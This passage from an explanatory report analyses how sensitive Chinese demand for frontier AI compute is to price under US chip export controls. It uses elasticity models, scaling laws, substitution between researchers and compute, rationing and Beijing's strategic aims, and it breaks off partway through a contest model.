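# How price-sensitive is Chinese demand for frontier AI compute?

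## What does it mean to ask how price-sensitive demand for AI compute is?

The price sensitivity of Chinese demand for AI compute is how much less computing power Chinese developers buy when its price rises. Compute is the processing that trains and runs AI models, and almost all of it happens on specialised chips in large data centres. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China, so a Chinese developer pays more than an American one for the same useful computation.

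A developer with a fixed budget then has to train a smaller model, or fewer of them. A developer that can get more money from its owners, investors or government can still train the model it had planned by spending more. The controls directly slow Chinese AI development in the first case, whereas in the second they mostly make it more expensive. Economists use the price elasticity of demand to describe where a buyer falls between these two cases. Nobody has measured it for Chinese AI compute. Few buyers publish the prices they pay, their spending has risen for reasons unrelated to price, and at times they could not legally buy the chips they wanted at any price.

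### What a training run buys

Training consists of simple arithmetic steps, which a cluster of chips carries out over weeks or months. These steps are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. A frontier training run, one at or near the largest scale any developer has reached at the time, now takes well over 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros).

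Equipment accounts for most of the cost of compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, averaged the hardware and energy costs of models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. AI chips made up 44%, the rest of the server 29%, the network connecting the servers 17% and electricity 9%. The sample ends in 2023 and the breakdown excludes buildings and staff, but it still shows that a rise in chip prices raises the price of compute by a smaller percentage. If chip prices alone rose by 50%, these costs would rise by 22%.

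Chips also remain usable after a training run, so the run's cost depends on whether one counts their full purchase price or only the value they lose during training. Cottier and colleagues estimate that for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, this loss in value plus energy came to $40 million. Acquiring the hardware cost about $800 million. A developer that owns its cluster has to find the full purchase price in advance, while one that rents pays by the hour.

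For renters the conversion from FLOP to dollars is short. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, needs about 11 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Both the utilisation and the price are well inside the ranges that Denain and Wu assume. Ten thousand chips would finish the run in roughly 47 days.

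Five thousand chips would need about three months, so a developer short of chips can train for longer instead, up to a point. Training times for frontier language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, according to the research group Epoch AI. It also sees economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months.

### How export controls raise the cost of a FLOP

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has widened its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment unevenly since October 2022, as the law firm Morrison Foerster recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since November 2023 exporters have also needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, a requirement that the bureau restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. In January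 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the regime. Officials now judge applications for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, and shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The arrangement also carried a 25% tariff, as AsiaOne reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules on rented compute by requiring suppliers to get a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, in any country, that provides significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

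These measures raise the cost of a FLOP through every term in the formula above. Weaker chips have a lower peak speed. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip at the end of 2025, had about three-quarters of the H200's processing power, based on figures in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Huawei's software also malfunctions more, according to IFP, especially in large clusters, and the lost hours lower utilisation. The H800 matches the peak speed of Nvidia's unrestricted H100 but has slower memory and slower links between chips, so Denain and Wu assume a lower utilisation. Scarcity raises the hourly price, as does indirect supply, because smugglers and overseas data centres can charge for their risk and trouble.

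The cost premium combines all this into one figure, the percentage by which a unit of usable compute costs a Chinese developer more than an unrestricted buyer. IFP put it at about 50% for a training cluster of H200s, compared with one built from Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The premium differs for other chips and other routes, but 50% is convenient for working through the arithmetic. A fall in utilisation from 30% to 20% would produce the same premium without any change in listed prices.

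### What elasticity measures

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. It is normally negative because buyers buy less when the price goes up. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and -1.

Spending is price times quantity, so it can rise even as purchases fall. If the elasticity is -0.2, a 1% price rise reduces purchases by 0.2% and increases spending by about 0.8%. Keeping purchases unchanged would have taken 1% more money, so the buyer has covered four-fifths of the extra cost. Absorption means paying a higher price out of a larger budget instead of buying less compute. For a small price rise, the share absorbed is 1 plus the elasticity.

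For a price rise as large as 50%, the shares differ slightly from that rule. If the elasticity is constant over the whole rise, the new quantity is the old quantity times 1.5 to the power of the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Change in compute | Change in spending | Share of extra cost absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +50% | 100% |
| -0.2 | -8% | +38% | 77% |
| -0.5 | -18% | +22% | 45% |
| -1 | -33% | none | 0% |
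| -1.5 | -46% | -18% | below zero |

If the price of compute rises by 50%, a buyer with an elasticity of -0.5, which counts as inelastic, buys nearly a fifth less compute but spends 22% more. Someone who saw only the spending might conclude that the controls had done nothing. At an elasticity of -1, the buyer's spending would not change, but it would get a third less compute.

Forecasts often include assumptions about elasticity without calling them that. To estimate how much compute China would gain from H200 exports, IFP assumed that the country would spend the same amount as it would have on a better chip and get 70% as much compute for it. Fixed spending implies an elasticity of -1. But in the same report, IFP expects the Chinese government to subsidise at least part of the premium. If that money came on top of what firms already spend, the elasticity would be closer to zero.

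Subsidies also mean we have to specify which price we are using. If a city refunds a fifth of a lab's rental bill, the lab decides how much compute to rent based on a lower price than its supplier charges. For export controls, the relevant elasticity uses the price before any subsidy and combines spending by firms, investors and the state, because a given amount of compute supports the same training run whoever pays for it.

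Elasticity in the strict sense measures how the amount of physical computation developers buy, in FLOP, responds to price. But developers care about effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so they can also respond to a higher price by writing better algorithms. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT), reports that Chinese developers have done a good deal of this. A lab that buys 18% fewer FLOP needs about 22% more efficiency to keep its effective compute constant, and this alone does not help it catch up with other labs. *Silent Saboteurs*, an early 2025 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, argued that developers outside China would adopt the same techniques and use them to build bigger models, without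 cutting their compute budgets.

### Movements, shifts and rationing

An elasticity describes a movement along a demand curve: how much less buyers take when the price rises and everything else stays the same. In China, much else has changed since 2024. According to official figures cited by BOFIT, Chinese models processed around 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day at the beginning of 2024 and about 140 trillion a day in March 2026. When use grows more than a thousandfold, firms want more compute at every price, so the whole curve shifts outward.

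China's chip imports show how a shift in demand can be mistaken for a response to price. According to BOFIT, their value rose by 58% year on year in the first seven months of 2026 and their volume by around 8%, so the average price rose by about 46%. These figures cover chips of all kinds, and some of the rise in the average price may come from a shift toward more expensive chips. Demand grew while prices rose, so we can't tell from the volume how much more China would have imported at the old prices. Treating the figures as movement along a single demand curve would give an elasticity of about +0.2, which would wrongly imply that higher prices made Chinese buyers want more chips. Any comparison of AI budgets before and after the controls risks the same mistake.

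Rationing, by contrast, means that buyers cannot get all they would buy at the going price. Companies asked Washington for permission to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and got it for 879,868, about one in four, according to records released by a congressional committee and reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's share of the approvals was 150,000. Not all the approved chips arrived, because Beijing was also holding back imports. AsiaOne reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 and that several of the big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped its licensed shipments.

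Under a strict ration, willingness to pay has no effect on quantity. Each buyer has a reservation price, the highest price it will pay before going without, but a firm that would pay triple the list price for an H200 gets no more of them than a firm that would barely pay the list price. If the price of the rationed chips then rises and everyone still takes the full allotment, demand looks perfectly inelastic, even though the data reflect only the size of the allotment. The 3.4 million is also a poor measure of demand, because an applicant who expects a cut has reason to ask for extra.

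Most real cases fall in between. A firm that cannot get H200s may turn to Huawei, smuggled chips or a data centre abroad. As long as one of these has spare capacity, the limit on H200s in effect raises the price of compute. Once they run short too, paying more no longer gets the firm more compute. In December 2025, IFP expected Chinese output of AI chips to reach only 1–2% of American production in 2026, which suggests that domestic supply could not fill a large gap at any price in the short run.

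### Which demand, and whose

A lab buys compute for its largest training run, for other research and for serving users, and there is no reason to expect demand for all three to respond to price in the same way. The largest run is a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 and, over slightly later periods, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese labs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The ranges around these estimates are wide, particularly for MiniMax.

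This gives a lab room to protect its biggest run. If a lab with Z.ai's proportions had a fixed research budget and compute prices rose 50%, keeping the final run at full size would mean cutting all other research compute by about 38%, compared with 33% if it cut everything equally. Its demand for total research compute would have an elasticity of -1, while its demand for compute for the frontier run would have an elasticity of zero. The cuts would hurt the lab later, because it uses those experiments to decide what to put into the next run. Still, an elasticity for total compute can't be applied directly to frontier training runs.

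Providers serve users for commercial reasons. Each query brings in revenue, or at least helps win customers, and a provider can raise its prices, limit use or offer a smaller model. The token counts above measure this kind of demand and give little information about training, which competes for the same chips and money. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that compute cost MiniMax, Z.ai and the American lab Anthropic more than everything else combined. For firms like these, a further 50% rise in compute prices, if absorbed in full, would add at least a quarter to total costs.

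Buyers differ in how they pay for compute. The large platform firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, own data centres, train their own models and rent computing power to others, and they can draw on profits from shopping, games or advertising. Independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai have much less money to draw on. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax rents all its research compute and Z.ai apparently rents most of it, so these two pay a cloud provider's hourly rate. The state-owned telecom companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom buy servers for their own clouds. State bodies, including local governments and public research institutes, also buy capacity, often to provide it to firms in their region.

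Most of China's frontier AI developers are private companies, so the state backs the sector mainly through policy and funding rather than ownership. The government sets the direction through programmes such as AI+, which aims to spread AI through industry and public services. On the supply side, state-backed funding helps chipmakers bear the losses from low manufacturing yields, according to Rhodium Group. Local governments also subsidise some users of computing power directly. But Beijing wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, and its limits on H200 imports have kept them from getting hardware that would have lowered their costs.

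## How should a training budget respond when compute costs more?

A developer that can get chips at some price still has to decide how much compute to buy. Economists model the developer as choosing C, the compute used in a training run, measured in FLOP, to maximise V(C) - pC. Here p is the price of one FLOP, and V(C) is the value to the developer, in money, of a model trained with that much compute. That value can include sales, prestige or anything else the developer would pay for. V(C) - pC is therefore the value left over after paying for the compute.

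At the best choice, the last FLOP is worth exactly what it costs. In symbols, V′(C) = p, where V′(C) is the value of one more FLOP. Returns normally diminish, so V′(C) falls as C grows, and V″(C), the rate at which it changes, is negative. When p rises, the developer cuts C until the last remaining FLOP is worth the new price. Differentiating V′(C) = p gives dC/dp = 1 ÷ V″(C), and multiplying by p/C turns this into percentages:

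elasticity = V′(C) ÷ (C × V″(C))

Multiplying the value of compute, V, by ten makes both V′ and V″ ten times larger, so the elasticity stays the same. A developer that values AI ten times as much buys more compute at every price, but it responds to a price rise in the same proportion. Evidence that Chinese firms and leaders prize AI is therefore not enough to show that Chinese demand is inelastic. Demand is inelastic only if V is also sharply curved, so that each FLOP cut from the plan would hurt much more than the one before.

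### What scaling laws imply

Suppose every doubling of compute adds the same amount of value, so V(C) = a × ln C for some constant a. Then V′(C) = a/C, and setting this equal to the price p gives pC = a. The developer spends the same sum whatever the price, so its elasticity is exactly -1 and a 50% price rise cuts its compute by a third.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for comparing models, rise almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A developer that values every point on that scale equally has a price elasticity of -1. If each point is worth more than the last, the response is stronger. For example, if value grows with the square root of compute, the elasticity is -2, and a 50% price rise cuts the compute used in a training run by more than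 half.

Researchers who plan training runs usually work with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They train a series of small models and fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with scale:

loss = E + B × C^(-k)

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, B is a constant, and k measures how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. If the value of a model is proportional to the fall in loss, V′(C) is proportional to C^(-k-1), and the price elasticity of demand for compute is -1/(1+k). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) solves the same problem for the compute that serves users and finds the same elasticity.

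Published scaling laws often have two exponents, α for the number of model parameters and β for the amount of training data. If a developer splits its compute optimally between parameters and data, k = αβ/(α+β). The best-known pair of exponents comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to 240 of the data points, recovered from a published chart, because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lists exponents for three newer model families.

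| Source of the exponents | k | Elasticity | Change in compute if the price rises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.155 | -0.87 | -30% |
| Chinchilla, fitted again by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | -0.85 | -29% |
| Three families listed by Hao and Merrill | 0.10 to 0.11 | -0.91 to -0.90 | -31% |
| Typical fit without irreducible loss | 0.05 | -0.95 | -32% |

The last row reflects a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), in which nearly all studies that leave out E get a k of about 0.05. Leaving out E biases the result and, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. The other rows are therefore the better guide.

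Even those exponents are uncertain at the frontier. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four published sets of training runs for alternative curves that match the data at least as well as the standard fit. When extrapolated far beyond the data, the curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The exponents also describe only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Labs have published little about how additional compute improves reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts.

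The elasticity hardly depends on k. Doubling the largest k in the table gives an elasticity of -0.74, and an elasticity of -0.2 would require a k of 4, over twenty times the largest measured value. A developer that simply values lower loss would cover 5% to 15% of a small price rise by spending more, and the rest by training a smaller run.

Hao and Merrill also model the customers of a monopolist that sells tokens. Each customer starts paying once the AI model is good enough for their purposes. They derive upper limits on how fast training compute should grow as hardware improves. If the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, the FLOP in the most profitable training run grow at most with the square of FLOP per dollar, which would allow an elasticity as strong as -2. But Hao and Merrill expect that these limits can be tightened, so the result doesn't justify abandoning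 -1 as a starting point.

### Budgets and targets

Few labs choose the size of a run by maximising a formula. Managers may instead set a fixed compute budget, M. The lab then buys C = M/p, so the elasticity is again -1. An outsider who saw only spending figures could not tell this lab from one whose value is logarithmic in compute until the prospects for AI improved. The lab with logarithmic value would then spend more, while the lab with a fixed budget would spend the same amount.

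Suppose a lab needs a model that matches a particular competitor's and regards anything weaker as worthless. This fixed capability target takes a set number of FLOP, so the elasticity of demand is zero until the price passes the lab's reservation price, at which point the lab cancels the run. On H800 chips at $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million, and a 50% premium raises this to about $34 million. A lab that values the finished model at $40 million trains the same model at either price. A lab that values it at $30 million has a reservation price of about $2.67 per chip-hour, so it cancels the run when the price rises to $3.

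Cancellations can make a group of such labs look moderately sensitive to price. If a 50% price rise ends two of ten equally large runs, total compute falls by 20%, an elasticity of about -0.55. The eight remaining runs are as large as before, so the fall in total compute is a misleading guide to whether China's largest models will be smaller.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) treats minimizing loss for a given budget and minimizing the cost of reaching a given loss as two versions of one problem. The same mix of model size, data and training solves both. The price elasticity of demand for compute therefore depends on both the technology and whether the people who approve a training run fix its budget or its target loss. A race with a rival, or a state that covers financial losses, may push them toward fixing the target loss.

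A shortage of data can have a similar effect. In another version of Hao and Merrill's model, the firm trains on all the text it has, and the amount of text determines the best model size. The number of FLOP then does not depend on the price of compute, so spending rises in proportion to that price. Hao and Merrill assume that the firm keeps using all its data however expensive compute becomes, which cannot hold at every price.

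### Compute as one input among several

Labs also pay researchers, who can find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. The Hicks–Marshall rule, named after the economists John Hicks and Alfred Marshall, describes demand for one input among several:

elasticity = -[(1 - s) × σ + s × η]

Here s is compute's share of total cost. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace compute with other inputs. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers, the lab uses σ% less compute per researcher. η (eta) is the price elasticity of demand for the final product, written as a positive number.

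A 1% rise in the price of compute raises the cost of the product by s%, so customers buy s × η% less of it. The lab also uses (1 - s) × σ% less compute per unit, because it relies more on its researchers. This rule assumes that the lab passes its costs on to customers and can hire without driving up wages. If every Chinese lab tries to hire the same few hundred people, wages rise and the lab replaces less compute than the rule implies. The rule is also exact only for small price changes, so it gives a rough answer for a 50% rise.

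Epoch AI found that compute makes up more than half the costs of MiniMax and Z.ai, which suggests a value of about 0.6 for s. For η, *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a study of AI's future power use, uses 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing services. The range is an assumption rather than an estimate, based on the idea that computing costs are a small part of what AI services are worth to users.

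If nothing can replace compute (σ = 0) and customers hardly react to prices (η = 0.2), the elasticity is -(0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.2) = -0.12. A 50% price rise then cuts compute by about 5% and raises spending by 43%. These assumptions support treating the controls as a tax that Chinese developers simply pay. If researchers can replace compute easily (σ = 2.58) and customers care more about price (η = 0.7), the elasticity is -(0.4 × 2.58 + 0.6 × 0.7) = -1.45. The same price rise then cuts compute by about 44% and spending by 17%.

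The value of η depends on whose costs have gone up. If only one lab pays more, its customers can switch to another, so η is high. If every Chinese lab pays the same premium, customers who choose only among Chinese models gain less by switching, so η should be lower. It should be higher abroad, where Chinese labs also compete with American labs that pay no premium.

A lab that does not sell the result of its run can use the rule too. η then measures how far the lab lowers its ambitions when a given capability becomes dearer. It is 0 for a lab with a fixed target, and 1 for a lab with a fixed budget for chips and researchers together. With s at 0.6, the elasticity of demand for compute is:

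| | σ = 0 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target (η = 0) | 0 | -0.4 | -1.03 |
| Some flexibility (η = 0.5) | -0.3 | -0.7 | -1.33 |
| Fixed research budget (η = 1) | -0.6 | -1 | -1.63 |

If a lab has a fixed research budget and nothing can replace compute, its price elasticity of demand for compute is only -0.6, compared with -1 for a budget set aside for compute alone, because the lab cuts staff along with chips. A lab that keeps its capability target could also have an elasticity of about -1. After a 50% price rise, it would use a third less compute and hire more researchers to reach the same target. Whether this is realistic depends on σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute.

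### How easily can researchers replace compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips, which also depends on σ. Their 27 yearly observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various points between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, labs should have shifted strongly toward compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore measured how research compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to compute prices, allowing for permanent differences between firms.

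Whitfill and Wu first measured compute in FLOP and estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, at 2.58 with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that the two are close substitutes. But a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so labs need to run some experiments near the scale of their best models, and those experiments get bigger every year. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced FLOP with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. This time σ was -0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

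The gap between the two versions persists in Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. Estimates from the first version range from 0.89 to 2.77, depending on the years, the firms, and how they calculate prices and correct for bias. Estimates from the second range from -0.77 to 0.13, and the negative values, which make no sense in the theory, are effectively zero. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89, which comes from a different way of calculating compute prices, is below 1 and would make compute and researchers mild complements.

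Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every firm in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio also looks doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. An error in the ratio would distort σ only if the size of the error changed over time.

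The evidence is also hard to apply to China because the sample includes DeepSeek only for 2023 and 2024. Almost all the price variation comes from compute getting cheaper during a boom, when labs had many other reasons to buy more, whereas export controls make compute more expensive. Labs may find it harder to cut back when prices rise than to buy more when prices fall.

Later work has not narrowed the range. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Anson Ho and Whitfill also call for randomised compute budgets in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Without such data, people use estimates from elsewhere. Forethought's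 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, quotes an Epoch AI argument that relies on an estimate of 0.7 for capital and labour in American manufacturing. With s at 0.6, that figure would contribute -0.28 to the elasticity of demand for compute, compared with zero or about -1 for Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

AI labs are replacing some research labour with compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by its models had grown a hundredfold in six months. A lab that replaces experiments with AI agents still needs compute to run them, so when compute gets more expensive, so do the agents. As labs rely more on agents, compute's share of costs, s, moves toward 1 and the elasticity approaches -η. The response to higher prices then depends less on substituting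 people for compute and more on the size of the budget.

### Fewer FLOP, the same effective compute

Researchers replace compute mainly by improving algorithms, so effective compute can hold steady while FLOP fall. Higher compute prices make these improvements more valuable. An improvement that saves 10% of a $100 million compute bill is worth $10 million. If compute prices rise by half, the same improvement is worth $15 million, so some projects that were not worth a researcher's time become worthwhile. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American chip controls had this effect on Chinese developers, with DeepSeek as their main example.

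How much this helps depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, and they use threefold in their own calculations. A lab that has lost a third of its FLOP needs a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency to get back to its planned effective compute. This takes about four and a half months at threefold a year, two months at the fastest estimate, and a year at the slowest.

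The lab would have made much of this progress anyway, and with its original FLOP it would have ended up further ahead. The price rise therefore sets it back by a few months, and it can remove that delay only by finding improvements that it would otherwise have missed and that its rivals do not copy. Some evidence also suggests that better algorithms help large runs most. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate pretraining progress at 2.5-fold a year at the frontier, compared with 1.5-fold at small scale. If so, a lab that moves to smaller runs would gain less from each new method.

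Efficiency also changes how many FLOP a lab wants. If an algorithm doubles efficiency, effective compute costs half as much, so the lab wants more of it, but each unit takes half the FLOP. At an elasticity of -1 these effects cancel, and the lab buys as many FLOP as before. At -0.5 it buys 29% fewer and still ends up with 41% more effective compute. At -1.5 it buys 41% more FLOP. A fall in a Chinese lab's training FLOP therefore does not prove that a higher price caused it, because a lab with inelastic demand would buy fewer FLOP as its efficiency improved, even at a constant price per FLOP.

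### How the response changes over time

A lab that already owns its chips can finish its planned run when prices rise. It has paid for the hardware, so the only extra cost is the rent it could have earned by leasing it out. Its elasticity may be close to zero for a few months, but owning chips doesn't protect a lab for long in a growing industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a lab that stops buying loses about 70% of its share of the world's compute in twelve months.

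New purchases take time too. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a lab can rent a modest number of chips within days, but buying tens of thousands usually takes around half a year. A firm that ordered before the price rise may still receive chips at the old price. Its spending and compute reflect decisions made months earlier, so comparing them with today's price will show little response.

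Redesigning software is slower. Engineers have to adapt training code to a different chip, find out why runs fail on it and test whether a cheaper method still works at full scale. Customers also need time to change suppliers or cut their use of AI. σ and η are therefore larger in the long run. For example, if s is 0.6, σ is 0.1 and η is 0.2, the elasticity is -0.16, and a 50% price rise reduces compute by 6%. If σ later reaches 1 and η reaches 0.7, the elasticity is -0.82, and the same price rise reduces compute by 28%.

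For labs that rent compute, the order can be reversed, with demand most sensitive to price in the first months. A lab with a fixed annual budget and an expiring contract pays the new price at once and has to cut its compute by a third. The next year it can ask its investors for more money, so whether its demand stays that sensitive depends on whether anyone will pay the difference.

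## Why might a strategic buyer ignore the price?

The Chinese state might pay the difference, or back firms that do, if it wanted frontier AI badly enough. The argument for this has four premises: that advanced AI will decide which countries are powerful, or even secure; that compute costs little compared with what that power and security are worth; that China has to match whatever its American rivals build; and that the state can always find more money when firms run out. If all four hold, China's elasticity of demand for training compute is close to zero.

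In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, the engineering professor Rakesh Kumar (2025) expects China to be "willing to absorb any higher upfront costs", especially for military and strategic technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that China has enough energy to make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. Patel doubted that China could make enough chips. Huang also has a commercial interest in the argument, because US export controls reduce Nvidia's sales.

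Supporters of the controls can accept the first premise and still reject the conclusion. Barath Harithas's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the American think tank CSIS, describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) will dominate for a century. Yet Harithas expects China's improvised clusters to fail in the long run as compute requirements rise. A supporter quoted by The Cipher Brief says the controls work because they impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI.

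Chinese officials and economists mostly argue that AI is strategically important and needs state support, not that China should buy compute at any price. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology in which China should "win superiority", according to a state media report translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other technologies. Cheng Shi, chief economist at ICBC International, argues that markets alone will not fund AI adequately and that China's policy banks and state investment funds can provide "patient capital", according to China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*. These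 statements show a willingness to spend, but not how spending would change if compute became 50% more expensive.

### A large prize and a small bill

The first premise can be true without making demand inelastic, because elasticity in the basic model of a training budget doesn't depend on the size of the prize. High stakes do raise the buyer's reservation price (the most it would pay), which matters if the buyer faces an all-or-nothing choice.

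A strategic buyer may ignore a higher price for compute if the cost is still small relative to the prize, and that cost depends on the size of the training run. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that training xAI's Grok 3 took around 4 × 10^26 FLOP. On H800s at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation, that run would cost about $900 million, and a 50% premium would add $450 million. The premium would be less than 0.1% of the roughly $506 billion China spent on research and development in 2024 (Goodrich, 2025, *Beijing Calls for “Extraordinary Measures” to Boost Tech Self-Sufficiency*).

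Berg and Ho also estimate that an American national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. At the same rental rates, the run would cost about $450 billion, and the premium would add $225 billion. Better chips would reduce both figures, but no government could treat the premium as negligible.

Demand for compute can be sensitive to price even when compute is a small part of the buyer's costs. In the Hicks–Marshall rule, when compute's share of total cost, s, is close to zero, the elasticity is close to -σ, where σ measures how easily the buyer can replace compute with something else. Suppose compute is 5% of the cost of a national technology programme and η is 0.5. The elasticity is -0.12 if σ is 0.1, but -0.98 if σ is 1. A state can therefore ignore the price of a small input when it has no substitute, but it will switch if it has a good one, however important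 the programme is.

In his article, Kumar argues both that China will absorb higher costs and that clever software can greatly reduce the number of chips it needs. The first claim suggests that chip demand is insensitive to price, while the second implies a high σ and therefore a large fall in chip purchases when prices rise. Both could still support his view that the controls barely slow China, since effective compute might hold up even as FLOP fall.

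Huang's appeal to cheap energy is weaker as an argument about cost, because electricity makes up only 9% of the cost of training in the breakdown by Cottier and colleagues. A developer that needed twice as many chips, servers and network links at the same unit prices would pay about 80% more even if its electricity were free.

### Compute or independence?

Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 suggests that it does not want compute at any price. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but by mid-May 2026 no chips had been sold because Beijing objected, according to Brookings. Only a fraction of the approved chips got through later. A government that cared only about the size of next year's training runs would have let the chips in while subsidising Huawei.

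The Chinese state seems to care more about ending its dependence on American suppliers than about price. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* quotes the view that escaping the American chokehold matters more than "temporary advances". The party's recommendations for the five-year plan, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, call for "extraordinary measures" in integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software and other core technologies. So the state may well ignore the price of a Chinese chip, but that doesn't mean it ignores the price of compute. Buying Chinese chips regardless of price can leave AI developers with less compute. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* describes Chinese companies seeking high-end American compute while the state pursues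 self-sufficiency.

Specialists also disagree about how Beijing views competition in AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 Politburo session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute says the leadership probably regards falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks it expects to compete through adoption across the economy instead of racing to AGI. Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that the official summary does not mention AGI or large language models. If Loke is right, much of AI's value to Beijing comes from wide use, and it could tolerate a slightly smaller training run.

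### Why rivalry is not enough

The standard model of a contest leaves room for economising, even in a race. In this model, known as a Tullock contest, each player's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to its rival's. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) distinguishes such contests from all-pay auctions, in which the player who makes the greatest effort is certain to win.

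Suppose China trains with x₁ FLOP at a cost of c₁ each, the United States trains with x₂ at c₂, and both value winning at V. China chooses x₁ to maximise:

V × x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂) - c₁ × x₁

At the best choice, one more FLOP raises the expected prize by exactly its cost, so V × x₂ ÷ (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁. The American condition is the same with the subscripts swapped. Dividing one condition by the other gives c₁x₁ = c₂x₂, which means that the two sides spend equal sums. Adding them gives x₁ + x₂ = V ÷ (c₁ + c₂). China's compute is therefore:

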